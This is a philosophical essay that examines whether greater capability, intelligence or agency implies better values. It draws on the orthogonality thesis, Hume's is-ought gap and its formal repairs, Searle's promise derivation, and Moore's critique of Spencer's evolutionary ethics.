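# Whether greater capability or agency implies better values

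## The claim and its terms

Many people believe that a being which is more complex, more intelligent or more of an agent than another will, for that reason, care about more worthwhile things. An early example is Plato, who thought that a city could trust its philosopher-kings with unchecked power because their education acquaints them with goodness itself. On J. L. Mackie's reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), that knowledge alone impels them to pursue goodness. The belief also appears in discussions of machines. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, describes an "unspoken assumption" that a system which performs better will also be more moral. Whether the belief is true is a question for ethics, the study of how to live and act, and for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them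 are true and how anyone could find out.

### The missing premise

In its barest form the inference has two lines:

- B exceeds A in capability.
- So B's values are better than A's.

"Capability" here covers complexity, intelligence and agency. An agent's values are the things it aims at or cares about for their own sake.

The upper line is a descriptive claim, one about how things are, and an observer could check it by watching A and B solve problems. The lower line is a normative claim, one about what is good, right or ought to be done. For example, a person can accept the descriptive claim that an antibiotic will cure an infection and still wonder about the normative claim that the doctor ought to prescribe it.

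The upper line includes no claim about the quality of anyone's values, so as it stands the inference is no better than "B is taller than A, so B sings better". The conclusion may still be true, but the inference needs a bridge premise that links a descriptive claim about minds to a normative claim about their values. The simplest candidate is "whatever exceeds another being in capability has better values". This premise makes the inference valid, but only by restating what the defender set out to prove, so most defenders offer a more informative one.

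One attempt comes from an online essay, *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*. Its author imagines a being ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. Such a being would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and if it were really rational it would start pursuing pleasure. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, separates three premises that reasoning of this kind requires:

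1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if all three premises are true, they don't fully support the inference from greater intelligence to better values, because they cover only agents above some threshold of intelligence. To conclude that a clever human has better values than a dull one when both are below that threshold, the defender must also assume that values improve as intelligence rises towards it.

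### Moral truth and moral motive

Häggström's opening premise is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. Some philosophers use the name for a weaker view, that moral claims purport to report facts and sometimes succeed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) explains. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes three groups of opponents. Noncognitivists think that moral judgements are not attempts to state truths; A. J. Ayer compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists think that moral judgements are attempts to state truths but always fail, much as an atheist thinks of claims about God's wishes. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think they depend on minds, as a diamond's price does and its being made of carbon does not.

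The choice between these views affects what the inference could mean. An error theorist cannot say that clever people have truer moral beliefs, because error theory holds that anyone who thinks stealing is right or wrong is mistaken. A non-objectivist can rank moral beliefs, but only against somebody's attitudes or practices, and must specify whose.

Moral realism also does not imply Häggström's premise that intelligent beings would learn the moral facts. If those facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, everyone could be wrong about them, so a realist who accepts the premise needs a separate argument for it.

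His last premise concerns motivation. Motivational internalists hold that whoever sincerely judges an act right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Externalists hold that the judgement moves a person only if she also has a suitable desire, such as the desire to do what is right. The two sides argue over the amoralist, a person who seems to make moral judgements like everyone else but is wholly indifferent to them. Externalists think such people are possible and may exist. Internalists answer that the amoralist either lacks moral concepts or does not mean what he says.

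The qualifier "at least somewhat" matters because internalists generally allow that a stronger desire can override the moral motive, or that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. As Dung (2024) points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, many accept only a conditional version, on which the judgement necessarily motivates people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. A very intelligent being might not meet the condition. None of these weaker versions would establish Häggström's premise, which requires that the agent actually act.

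Philosophers are divided on both questions. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism and about 26% towards anti-realism. The split on motivation was closer, with 41% for internalism and 45% for externalism. These figures do not show how many hold both realism and internalism, but Dung thinks it is clear that realists are more likely to be externalists.

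### Greater in what respect

Complexity is the easiest of the three kinds of capability to describe, though it too has several measures: how many parts a thing has, how many ways they interact, and how long a full description of it is. A weather system is complex by all three measures, even though it has no mind.

Intelligence is harder to define. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word for something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* recommends the term "efficiency" instead, because "intelligence" carries too many connotations. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, contrast instrumental intelligence with general intelligence, a broad ability to reason that on their account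 includes the ability to step back from a goal and assess it. An adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it and let the child win, while a chess program looks for the best move. Häggström doubts this contrast because he cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. He proposes to count all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a counterexample.

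He also notes that intelligence has many dimensions, and that an agent becomes more intelligent only if it gains on some of them and loses on none. By that standard, many pairs of agents, such as a gifted linguist and a gifted engineer, cannot be ranked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in the most general sense, as a being with the capacity to act. On the standard conception, to act is to do something intentionally. A being either has the capacity for intentional action or lacks it, so it is unclear what "more of an agent" could mean. Other accounts allow degrees of agency. The encyclopedia's discussion of action observes that fire is active in a way, but that ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that fire does not. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle sets human intentional action apart from both kinds of activity. Pacherie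 (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers who start from the human case struggle to give a positive account of the simpler forms. The claim that values improve as agency grows requires one of the accounts that allow degrees.

A cat and a hypothetical planning program show how far these readings can diverge. The program is modelled on AIXI, a mathematical scheme for an ideal reward-maximiser that Müller and Cannon discuss. It consists of a few pages of code with unlimited computing power, and its designers have given it the task of collecting points in whatever environment it is placed in.

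The cat is far more complex, since a few pages could not describe its body and brain. The program has far more instrumental intelligence and will out-plan the cat almost anywhere. Neither assesses its goals, since AIXI cannot revise its reward and cats, as far as anyone can tell, do not consider whether birds are worth stalking. The cat has more agency if agency means having ends that no one else assigned, but the program may have more if it means using a model of the world to choose means. So someone who claims that the greater being has better values has not yet said whether to prefer the cat's values or the program's.

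### Better in what sense

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble. More intelligent agents choose better instrumental goals almost by definition, because choosing them well is a large part of instrumental intelligence. The disputed inference is about final goals, which are the same as values in the sense defined above.

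A person who calls B's values better than A's may have any of five things in mind:

- B's moral beliefs are truer.
- B's motives are better.
- B's preferences are more coherent.
- B's life is more valuable, or B has higher moral status, meaning that its interests count for more.
- B's values outlast their rivals.

An argument for one of these does not establish another. This is clearest with belief and motive. A professor of moral philosophy can give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Dung observes that even strong internalists usually admit such people can exist, and deny only that their statements express genuine moral judgements. So an argument that intelligence improves a being's answers to moral questions does not show that it improves the being's motives.

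Language models allow a rough comparison of moral reasoning with values. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of the quality of moral reasoning, compared the scores of 14 models with the priority each gave to 16 classes of values, such as privacy, and found no significant correlation. With 14 models, only a strong correlation would have been significant, and the test does not treat any one set of reasonable values as correct. Still, the researchers had to measure the reasoning and the priorities separately.

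A person may hold true moral beliefs and act on them, yet still lack good motives. Michael Smith, an internalist, argues that a good person cares directly about justice or the welfare of her family. He says that someone who cares only about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, has "a fetish or moral vice". Externalists reply that a person can care about both doing right and her family.

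Preferences are coherent when they fit together. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has incoherent preferences. Better reasoning might well remove this kind of circularity, but an agent with coherent preferences can still want terrible things. Häggström's nearest human example of wholehearted dedication to one goal is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose.

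A being's moral worth is also distinct from the worth of its aims. On most views, a newborn has full moral status, though it has hardly begun to form values. Hedonium, which Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* and Häggström takes up, is a more extreme example. It is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. If pleasure is the only good, hedonium is immensely valuable, but its definition doesn't require it to aim at anything. If more complex beings have richer or morally weightier lives, that would affect how others should treat them, but it wouldn't show that others should trust their goals.

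"Better" can also mean "longer-lasting". *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth consistently lack general intelligence, and that mass extinctions do not favour the cognitively sophisticated. Lineages are not values, but we cannot assume that intelligence makes something better in this sense. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) links intelligence and values more closely. It argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living organisms because both serve survival and growth, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This would explain why evolved intelligence comes with values of some kind, but it leaves open whether those values are good.

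The coherence and survival readings also differ from the others because their conclusions are descriptive. An observer could establish that B's preferences contain no circles, or that B's values have lasted a thousand years, without holding any view about what is good. That makes the conclusion easier to reach, but a defender who wants a moral conclusion must add that coherent or lasting values are good.

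### How strong a link

The strongest version of the claim is that goodness consists in capability, so being more intelligent or more evolved is the same as being better. G. E. Moore attacked this kind of identification as the naturalistic fallacy.

A defender can concede that capability and good values are different things and still claim that high capability guarantees good values. A triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles, though these are different properties, and high capability might likewise always bring good values. A single possible agent with great capability and bad values would refute this claim. Morari defends a guarantee of this kind in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, arguing that ethical cognition is a constituent of intelligence, so a superintelligence bent on making paperclips would be a logical contradiction. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis directly denies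 the guarantee, holding that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

No single case could refute the weaker claim that greater capability makes better values more likely. Dung reads the philosopher Peter Railton as defending something close to this claim. On this reading, if a mind learns to respond to moral and non-moral features of a situation through connected processes, then systems that become highly intelligent will by default acquire moral abilities too. Dung adds that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are common. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) similarly concedes that smarter systems deal better, on average, with distant consequences and with the people affected, even though intelligence does not imply wisdom.

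The weakest version of the claim is that capability is only a sign of better values. Suppose that good schooling makes people both cleverer and kinder. Cleverness would then be some evidence of kindness, but a drug that only raised intelligence would make nobody kinder. If cleverness itself caused kindness, the drug would make people more likely to be kind. The two claims fit the same survey data equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when someone deliberately makes a mind more capable.

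### Candidate bridge premises

Defenders have offered, or could offer, premises that connect greater capability or agency to better values. These premises use different senses of "greater" and "better values", and some are of little use alone. For example, a greater ability to find moral truth leads to better motives only if the agent is also moved by the truth it finds.

- To be better just is to be more complex, more evolved or more intelligent.
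- A being's life or status has more worth the more complex the being is, or the further it has developed its capacities.
- Acting at all commits an agent to moral norms, and a fuller agent keeps to them more fully; the view that norms binding on every agent follow from what it is to be an agent goes by the name of constitutivism.
- There are moral truths, and better reasoners find more of them.
- Whoever recognises a moral truth is moved to act on it.
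- A mind cannot easily acquire high general intelligence without also becoming responsive to moral considerations.
- Better reasoning makes preferences more coherent, and more coherent preferences are better ones.
- Values that survive competition are better than those that lose, and more capable beings tend to hold the survivors.
- Among the people and machines that actually exist, greater capability goes with better values.

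## Whether logic allows a step from facts about minds to values

If facts about a being's mind logically implied that its values were good, nobody would need a bridge premise to connect them. The best-known reason to doubt this implication comes from a paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739).

### Hume's observation

Hume complains that every writer on morality he has read begins by reasoning about God or human affairs and then moves without notice from "is" to "ought". The change matters, he writes, because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", and he cannot see how anyone could deduce it from entirely different claims. Later philosophers turned this complaint into a general thesis, often called Hume's Law, that no normative conclusion follows validly from purely descriptive premises. An inference is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises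 are true.

The thesis is still controversial. Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2021) lists at least eighteen books and papers that defend some form of it and nearly as many that reject some form of it. Elizabeth Anscombe and the logician A. N. Prior appear on both sides.

According to Pigden's *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989), Hume relied on the general idea that the conclusion of a valid inference contains nothing that was not already in the premises. Hume knew mostly the logic of syllogisms, and the idea is true of them, since every term in the conclusion of a valid syllogism also appears in its premises.

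Hume thought that facts bear on morality. Pigden points out in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* that Hume defines a virtue as a mental quality that gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and then treats which qualities do so as a plain question of fact. That definition is a bridge premise. Hume's answer is that personal merit consists of qualities useful or agreeable to their owner or to other people. Intelligence could well be a merit on this account, but calling it one would not be a judgment of what its owner wants to do with it.

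Pigden takes Hume to be denying only that logic alone can get from "is" to "ought". The inference "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is comparable. The conclusion follows only because of what "bachelor" means, so the inference is not valid by its logical form alone.

### Prior's dilemma

Prior defended Hume's Law as a young man but published an argument against it in 1960. His example began with the premise that tea-drinking is common in England, but a premise about capability works just as well. We can join the descriptive claim "B solves every problem that A solves" and the normative claim "A ought to obey B" to get "Either B solves every problem that A solves, or A ought to obey B." Is the joined sentence descriptive or normative?

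- Suppose it is normative. It follows from "B solves every problem that A solves", because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is. So a descriptive premise has entailed a normative conclusion.
- Suppose it is descriptive. Add another descriptive premise, "B does not solve every problem that A solves." The two together entail "A ought to obey B". So descriptive premises have again entailed a normative conclusion.

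Hume's Law seems to fail either way. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, accepts that Prior refuted the law's most straightforward formulation, the one taught in introductory philosophy classes.

Still, the argument gives A no reason to obey B. If A accepts the joined sentence only because B solves the problems, A could equally have inferred one ending in "or A ought to disobey B". And the argument that concludes "A ought to obey B" needs the premise that B *fails* at something A can do, so B's superior ability cannot be the reason to obey. Using both arguments together would mean contradicting oneself about whether B solves all of A's problems.

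J. M. Shorter similarly complained, soon after Prior's paper appeared, that such conclusions are useless to anyone deciding what to do. But he had no proof that every future counterexample would be useless too. Pigden, Gerhard Schurz and Russell have each offered a proof of this general kind.

### Repairing the law

In Pigden's repair, an expression occurs vacuously in the conclusion of a valid inference if one can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the inference stays valid. For example, "B solves every problem that A solves" entails "Either B solves every problem that A solves, or A is a hedgehog", but "hedgehog" occurs vacuously in that conclusion, so we learn nothing about hedgehogs from the inference. Pigden then proves that no predicate can occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid inference unless it also occurs in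 the premises.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a valid inference has a word in its conclusion that is missing from its premises, and that this word is not idle, meaning that swapping it for some other word, say "hedgehog", makes the inference invalid. After the swap, the premises could be true and the new conclusion false. But the premises don't contain the original word, so reinterpreting it to mean "hedgehog" doesn't affect them. Under that reinterpretation, the premises could be true and the original conclusion false, which contradicts the assumption that the inference was valid.

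This answers Prior's argument without deciding whether his joined sentence is normative. When the sentence is a conclusion, the argument's validity doesn't depend on the word "ought". When it is a premise, "ought" is already among the premises, so its appearance in the conclusion is unsurprising.

A counterpart to another of Prior's examples is more useful. From "B is the most capable being in the city" it follows that if the most capable being in the city ought to rule, B ought to rule. Here too the inference doesn't depend on the meaning of "ought to rule", since it would still be valid with "is a hedgehog" in both places. But it does show that facts about capability contribute to a moral argument by identifying the being to which a bridge premise applies. They don't establish the bridge premise, which appears in the conclusion only as a condition.

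Pigden's theorem also shows that "B has better values than A" does not follow logically from "B exceeds A in capability" alone. The phrase "has better values than" does not appear in the premise, so if the inference were valid, it would stay valid with another relational phrase in its place. The same premise would then equally entail that B has *worse* values than A.

The theorem holds only if "ought" is an ordinary word whose meaning can vary from one interpretation to another. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treats "ought" as a logical word with a fixed role, like "not". In most of its systems, it is a logical truth that a thing and its opposite are never both obligatory. A logical truth follows from any premise, including one about B's problem-solving. The truth of this one also depends on the word "obligatory", since replacing it with "possible" makes the sentence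 false. A coin can land heads and can also fail to.

Pigden replies that deontic logic is a mistake. Many of its systems imply that the truths of logic ought to be true, which he thinks borders on nonsense, and its ban on conflicting obligations rules out moral dilemmas that some moralities allow. In *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997), Schurz offers a different repair for those who accept deontic logic. He keeps "ought" fixed and varies the predicates it governs. If a conclusion containing "ought" follows from premises without it, the conclusion still follows when those predicates are replaced with any others. So if facts about B's abilities entailed that A ought to obey B, they would also entail that A ought not to obey B.

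Schurz's theorem does not hold once a logic includes axioms in which the same clause appears both inside and outside the scope of "ought". The most familiar of these is that "ought" implies "can", which George Mavrodes used in 1964 as a counterexample to Hume's Law. If "ought" implies "can", then at least one kind of fact about capability has a normative consequence, because from "A cannot cure the disease" it follows that it is not the case that A ought to cure it.

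But this consequence does not help show that greater capability brings better values. Ability does not create a duty just because inability cancels one. If A learns to cure the disease, A loses an excuse for not curing it, but another premise has to establish that A ought to cure it. Schurz also proves that the conclusions added by this axiom and its most plausible relatives are what he calls practically trivial: whenever such a conclusion follows, the same conclusion without "ought" follows too. In the example, A's inability to cure the disease implies both that A has no duty to cure it and that A does not cure it.

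Russell's approach explains why Hume's Law seems right and why it has exceptions. Her logic uses a set of possible worlds, some of which count as superb. Something ought to be so if it is so in every superb world. A sentence is normative, on her definition, if changing only which worlds count as superb can turn it from true to false. "A ought to obey B" is normative because one can choose superb worlds in which A does not obey B. "B solves every problem that A solves" is not normative, because its truth doesn't depend on which worlds are superb.

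She then proves that non-normative premises never entail a normative conclusion unless their truth guarantees that no change of standards would make the conclusion false. Without that guarantee, there is a case in which the premises are true and a change of standards makes the conclusion false. The premises stay true after the change because they are non-normative, so the inference is invalid.

Prior's joined sentence counts as normative on this definition, but if B does solve all of A's problems, no change of standards can make it false. Deriving it from B's abilities therefore falls under the exception. When the joined sentence is a premise, along with the denial of B's superiority, the premises are normative. Mavrodes's inference also falls under the exception, because if there is no possible world in which A cures the disease, no choice of superb worlds can make it true that A ought to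 cure it.

An earlier version of the theorem, by Greg Restall and Russell, had no exception clause, and under it Prior's joined sentence was neither descriptive nor normative. Brown points out in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that this is not the thesis Prior attacked, because Prior assumed that every sentence is either descriptive or normative. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", which a law without exceptions rules out. The newer version answers both points. Russell's book on the subject is *Barriers to Entailment* (2023). Gratzl and Pavlović (2023), in *Is, Ought, and Cut*, use a different method to reach a related result, that in a range of deontic logics no purely normative conclusion follows non-trivially from purely descriptive premises, or vice versa.

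Russell's logic contains "ought" and "may" but not "better". Her general theorem allows for other kinds of change, though, so one could hold the facts about minds fixed and change the standard that ranks their values. Some standards rank B's values above A's and others do the reverse, and B solves the same problems whichever standard is correct. A defender of the inference might reply that no acceptable standard ranks the values of A, the less capable being, higher. Pigden warns of similar moves in deontic logic that the more interpretations a logician forbids, the more conclusions follow, and that substantial assumptions can slip in this way. A logician who forbids every standard that favours A is assuming a bridge premise and treating it as part of logic.

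### Deriving an "ought" from a promise

The most famous attempt to cross from "is" to "ought" relies on the meanings of words as well as on logical form. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts with a man who says something and ends with what the man ought to do:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith.
3. So Jones has put himself under an obligation to pay.
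4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle fills each gap with a further premise. To reach the promise, he adds that saying these words in English under the right conditions is promising, and that the conditions held: Jones was serious, and was not drugged, hypnotised or acting in a play. To reach the obligation, he adds that promising is by definition placing oneself under an obligation. Other things being equal, whoever places himself under an obligation is under one, and whoever is under an obligation ought to fulfil it. Searle says that all these added premises are either empirical or true by definition, and that none is a moral principle.

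The phrase "other things being equal" might seem to hide a moral judgement. Searle admits that people often have to make one, for example when Jones has promised to do something wrong, but he thinks none is needed when nobody has a reason to offer against paying. If that answer fails, the phrase can move into the conclusion, which becomes "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" and is still an "ought" statement.

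A harder objection concerns the institution of promising. An anthropologist studying Jones's society could go through the same five lines and mean by the second only that Jones did what these people call promising. Her last line would then mean that *according to them* Jones ought to pay, which is a report about their customs. Searle replies that this parallel derivation does not affect his own, because his lines, taken literally, still follow from one another. He also distinguishes whether to have promising at all, which people ask from outside the institution, from whether one ought to keep one's promises. He thinks the second question, when asked from inside the institution, is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides.

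This reply shows that a participant can go from the first line to the last, but not that someone who merely accepts the facts in the first line has to be a participant. Under the duelling code among gentlemen of a certain period, a slap with a glove was a challenge, and a man who was challenged was obliged to fight. Someone who thinks the code is bad can agree that a man was slapped and that the code requires him to fight, yet deny that he ought to. Promising may differ only in that most people accept the institution.

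Searle's derivation does not refute Pigden's theorem in any case, because the definitions Searle adds contain the words "obligation" and "ought". Searle thinks these definitions are harmless because they are tautologies, while Pigden is willing to count a definition that links moral words to non-moral ones as a moral premise. They disagree about whether accepting the definition of "promise" already commits a person to a view about what people ought to do. Pigden adds in *Hume on Is and Ought* that even Searle's supporters credit him with a conclusion that is evaluative but perhaps not moral.

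### A derivation from intelligence

A parallel derivation about capability might look like this:

1. B solves every problem that A solves, and others besides.
2. So B is more intelligent than A.
3. So B is a better judge than A of what is worth aiming at.
4. So B has better aims than A.

The step to "more intelligent" is reasonable if the problems are varied and the word means instrumental intelligence. But that meaning doesn't support the step to "better judge of what is worth aiming at", because a person can be very good at getting what they want and have no idea what is worth wanting. The defender could use "intelligent" in the broader sense that Müller and Cannon prefer, which includes the ability to assess goals. That gives the step to "better judge" more support but weakens the step to "more intelligent", because solving more problems in engineering and chess does not show that B assesses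 goals well.

The defender could include problems about what to value among the problems that B solves. This would help, but it would change the first premise. Saying that B correctly answers questions about what is worth pursuing implies that some answers are right, and a person who disagreed with B's ethics would dispute the premise. It would be normative on Russell's definition, because a change of moral standards could make B's right answers wrong. The last step, from judging well to aiming well, would still need a further claim about motives, which internalists and externalists dispute.

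Promising also differs from intelligence because Jones, in promising, does something whose recognised point is to bind him. B performs no such act by being clever, and A does nothing at all.

A society could supply the missing rule. Suppose that its magistrates are the people with the highest marks in an examination, and that citizens by definition owe magistrates obedience. Then, for any citizen A, "B had the highest mark" leads to "A ought to obey B" by steps just like Searle's. This derives an "ought" from intelligence, or at least from examination results. But the conclusion establishes only B's authority, not whether B has good values, and an outsider can still ask whether a society should choose its magistrates this way.

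A derivation that did not depend on an institution would have to start from something no one can opt out of, and Alan Gewirth's starts from action.

### How far the argument reaches

Hume's Law, in any of its repaired forms, shows that the inference from greater capability to better values is invalid without further premises. It does not show that the conclusion is false, or that no true premise would complete the inference. An argument from Häggström's three premises, for example, does not derive morality from facts about minds alone, because the first premise is that there are moral truths. A critic has to argue that at least one of the premises is false, and the logic of "ought" does not help with that.

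The law also implies less about the nature of morality than many philosophers have supposed. It does not refute ethical naturalism, the view that moral truths need no special moral facts beyond the ordinary ones, though some have thought it does. Pigden replies that no conclusion about hedgehogs follows logically from premises that lack the word "hedgehog", yet nobody infers that hedgehogs are set apart from the rest of the animal kingdom. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, and it took a discovery to establish that they name the same stuff. Goodness could likewise turn out to be identical with some natural property, even if this is not true by definition.

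Others have used the law to support noncognitivism, arguing that "ought" never follows from "is" because moral judgements are not statements of fact. Pigden thinks the general behaviour of logic explains the gap more simply. He is an error theorist, so he has no stake in defending moral facts. He concedes that the noncognitivist's argument may have some force if the gap depends on something peculiar to "ought", as it does on Schurz's account.

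So the strongest version of the claim, that being better just is being more capable, survives this kind of objection. G. E. Moore's open question argument is a different objection, based on meaning. Another is metaphysical. *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics* argues that the thesis that matters to philosophers here is about grounding rather than logic. The thesis is that non-ethical facts alone never fully ground ethical ones, meaning that they are never the whole of what makes an ethical fact hold. If that is true, B's intelligence could not by itself make B's values good. But it is a substantive claim about ethics, and the theorems of Pigden, Schurz and Russell do not prove it.

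Validity is also a demanding standard. Alongside Hume's Law, Russell proves that, apart from the same sort of exceptions, premises about the past never entail a conclusion about the future. Yet some forecasts are well supported. Greater capability might likewise be good evidence of better values without entailing them. To gather that evidence, an investigator would need a sample of more and less capable beings, and would have to judge which of them have good values on grounds other than their capability.

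## Whether "more evolved" or "more intelligent" can mean "better"

Hume's Law allows a definition to serve as the bridge premise. If "better" simply meant "more evolved" or "more intelligent", then proving that B was more evolved than A, for example, would also prove that B was better. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer argued at length that more evolved conduct is better conduct. G. E. Moore suspected him of relying on such a definition and made him the main example in his attack on evolutionary ethics.

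### Spencer's argument

Spencer, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), wanted to put right and wrong on a scientific basis, because he thought that moral rules were losing the authority that religion had given them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Conduct is the adjustment of acts to ends.
2. Conduct is more evolved when creatures adjust more acts to more ends, and do it more effectively, so that there is more life.
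3. People call things and acts good when they are well adjusted to their ends.
4. So the conduct that people call good is the more evolved conduct.
5. Life, on the whole, brings more pleasure than pain, so more of it is worth having.
6. So more evolved conduct is better.

Spencer supports the claim about evolution by comparing animals. A microscopic infusorium swims about at random and meets food or predators by chance. A cuttlefish explores crevices, chases fish and hides from larger animals in a cloud of ink. A cod must spawn a million eggs for two to reach breeding age, while an elephant detects food from far away and breaks off a branch to keep flies from its back. A longer life does not by itself make conduct more evolved, since an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing far less. He therefore multiplies the length of a life by its "breadth", the amount of activity in it.

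Spencer ranks conduct partly by capability, since adjusting acts to ends is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. But he also considers how creatures affect one another. A hawk, for example, feeds its brood by killing small birds, which then can't achieve their own ends. He concludes that conduct reaches its highest form only when each creature can achieve its ends without stopping others from doing the same, and when creatures also help one another, which for human beings requires permanent peace.

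By this point Spencer has changed his measure. He ranked the cuttlefish above the oyster because it did more for itself, but he ranks peaceful conduct above predatory conduct because it increases the total of everyone's life. A hawk that learns to catch twice as many birds rises on the first scale and may fall on the second. Spencer's reason for the change is that while some creatures succeed at others' expense, there is still room for more life overall. That may be true, but it favours peace only if the total matters more than the hawk's share. The concern for others comes from the decision to count the total, not from greater skill.

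Spencer's account of the word "good" has a similar gap. A good knife cuts, and a good billiards stroke sends the ball where the player wants it. He adds that a man can make a good defence in a fight whatever we think of his further aims, and that a good businessman may treat his dependents harshly. In these examples, we call the means good without judging the ends. To reach moral goodness, Spencer has to specify the ends as preserving oneself, raising offspring and furthering the lives of others, but an agent could adjust its acts superbly to different ends.

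Spencer recognizes that he needs the assumption about pleasure. If life were mostly misery, he says, conduct that prolonged it would deserve blame. He thinks that pessimists and optimists disagree about whether life is worth living but agree that the answer depends on whether it brings more pleasant feeling than unpleasant. He concludes that "the good is universally the pleasurable".

### Moore's charge

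Moore replied in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He focuses on the end of Spencer's second chapter, where Spencer says that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. Up to that point, Moore says, Spencer has tried to show only that such conduct is more evolved. According to Moore, Spencer then tells his readers that he has shown it to be better, without warning them that he "has omitted the most essential step in such a proof".

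Moore attributes the gap in Spencer's argument to the naturalistic fallacy, which Moore describes as identifying the simple notion that we mean by "good" with some other notion. Someone who half-consciously took "better" to mean "more evolved" would see no need to argue that the more evolved is better.

Moore's charge is famous, but he makes it with reservations. He says that the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau would be a clearer example of the fallacy than Spencer. He finds Spencer's language too loose to treat "better means more evolved" as Spencer's definite view. He also notes that Spencer offers a different theory in his third chapter, on which more evolved conduct is better only if life is pleasant on the whole. Moore concludes that Spencer's main view is probably hedonism: pleasure is the only good, and the direction of evolution is the best guide to getting more of it.

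Even then, he argues, the theory is unstable. Spencer thinks more evolved conduct is better if it produces more life and if life contains more pleasure than pain. Suppose one group has 10 years of life in total, with 9 units of pleasure in each year, and another has 50 years with 1 unit in each. The second group has more life, and that life is still worth living, so it meets both conditions. But it contains only 50 units of pleasure, compared with 90 for the first group, so a hedonist has to prefer the first. Spencer must therefore either count the quantity of life as good in itself or admit that his two conditions are not enough.

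David Weinstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* (revised in 2024), thinks Moore was wrong to find the fallacy in Spencer. He reads Spencer as a liberal utilitarian who took general happiness as the ultimate end and thought strict moral rights were the surest way to it. When John Stuart Mill seemed to class Spencer as an opponent of utilitarianism, Spencer wrote to protest. When T. H. Huxley accused him of confusing the good with the survival of the fittest, Spencer answered that "fittest" and "best" are not equivalent. Henry Sidgwick and other contemporaries also read him as a utilitarian.

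Weinstein and Moore disagree less than they seem to. Weinstein describes the charge against Spencer as confusing goodness with mere survivability, but Moore mostly objects to equating "more evolved" with "better", and he points out that a species we think far lower than ours might outlive us if the earth cooled. Moore also agrees that Spencer's main view is hedonist. But Spencer could be a utilitarian and still commit the fallacy, since a person can hold that only happiness is good either as a claim about value or as a definition of "good". Moore suspects that Spencer sometimes meant the definition, because Spencer denies that virtue can be defined except in terms of happiness.

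Spencer can be defended on Weinstein's reading, but his view then doesn't support inferring good values from capability. If Spencer was a utilitarian, more evolved conduct is better only to the extent that it makes life happier, and whether it does is a separate question.

### The open question argument

Moore's general reason for rejecting definitions of "good" is the open question argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains, he stated it in two slightly different ways, one about empty statements and one about pointless questions. Together they come to this:

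1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "N", where N is a description such as "pleasant" or "highly evolved".
2. Then "N things are good" tells us no more than "N things are N", and nobody who understands the words can seriously ask whether an N thing is good.
3. But people who understand the words do seriously ask this, and "N things are good" seems to tell them something.
4. So "good" does not mean the same as "N".
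5. So goodness is not the property of being N.

The same argument applies to "better" and the comparatives that matter for capability. Suppose one man wants his neighbour to recover from an illness, and another wants to humiliate nine former colleagues in a particular order, each by a method suited to that colleague's weaknesses. The wish for revenge is more complex by any reasonable measure. Someone who asks whether it is better has not misunderstood the word "complex", and neither have the many people who would answer that it is worse.

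"More intelligent" also doesn't mean "better" if it means more skilled at achieving goals. A fraudster may be more intelligent than every auditor he deceives, and we can still ask whether his goals are better than theirs. We can ask this even if "intelligent" includes the ability to assess goals, because a being might assess its goals accurately and still pursue bad ones. The definition would settle the question only if it restricted "intelligent" to beings with good goals. But then we would have to judge a being's goals before we could know it was intelligent, so we couldn't base that judgement on its intelligence.

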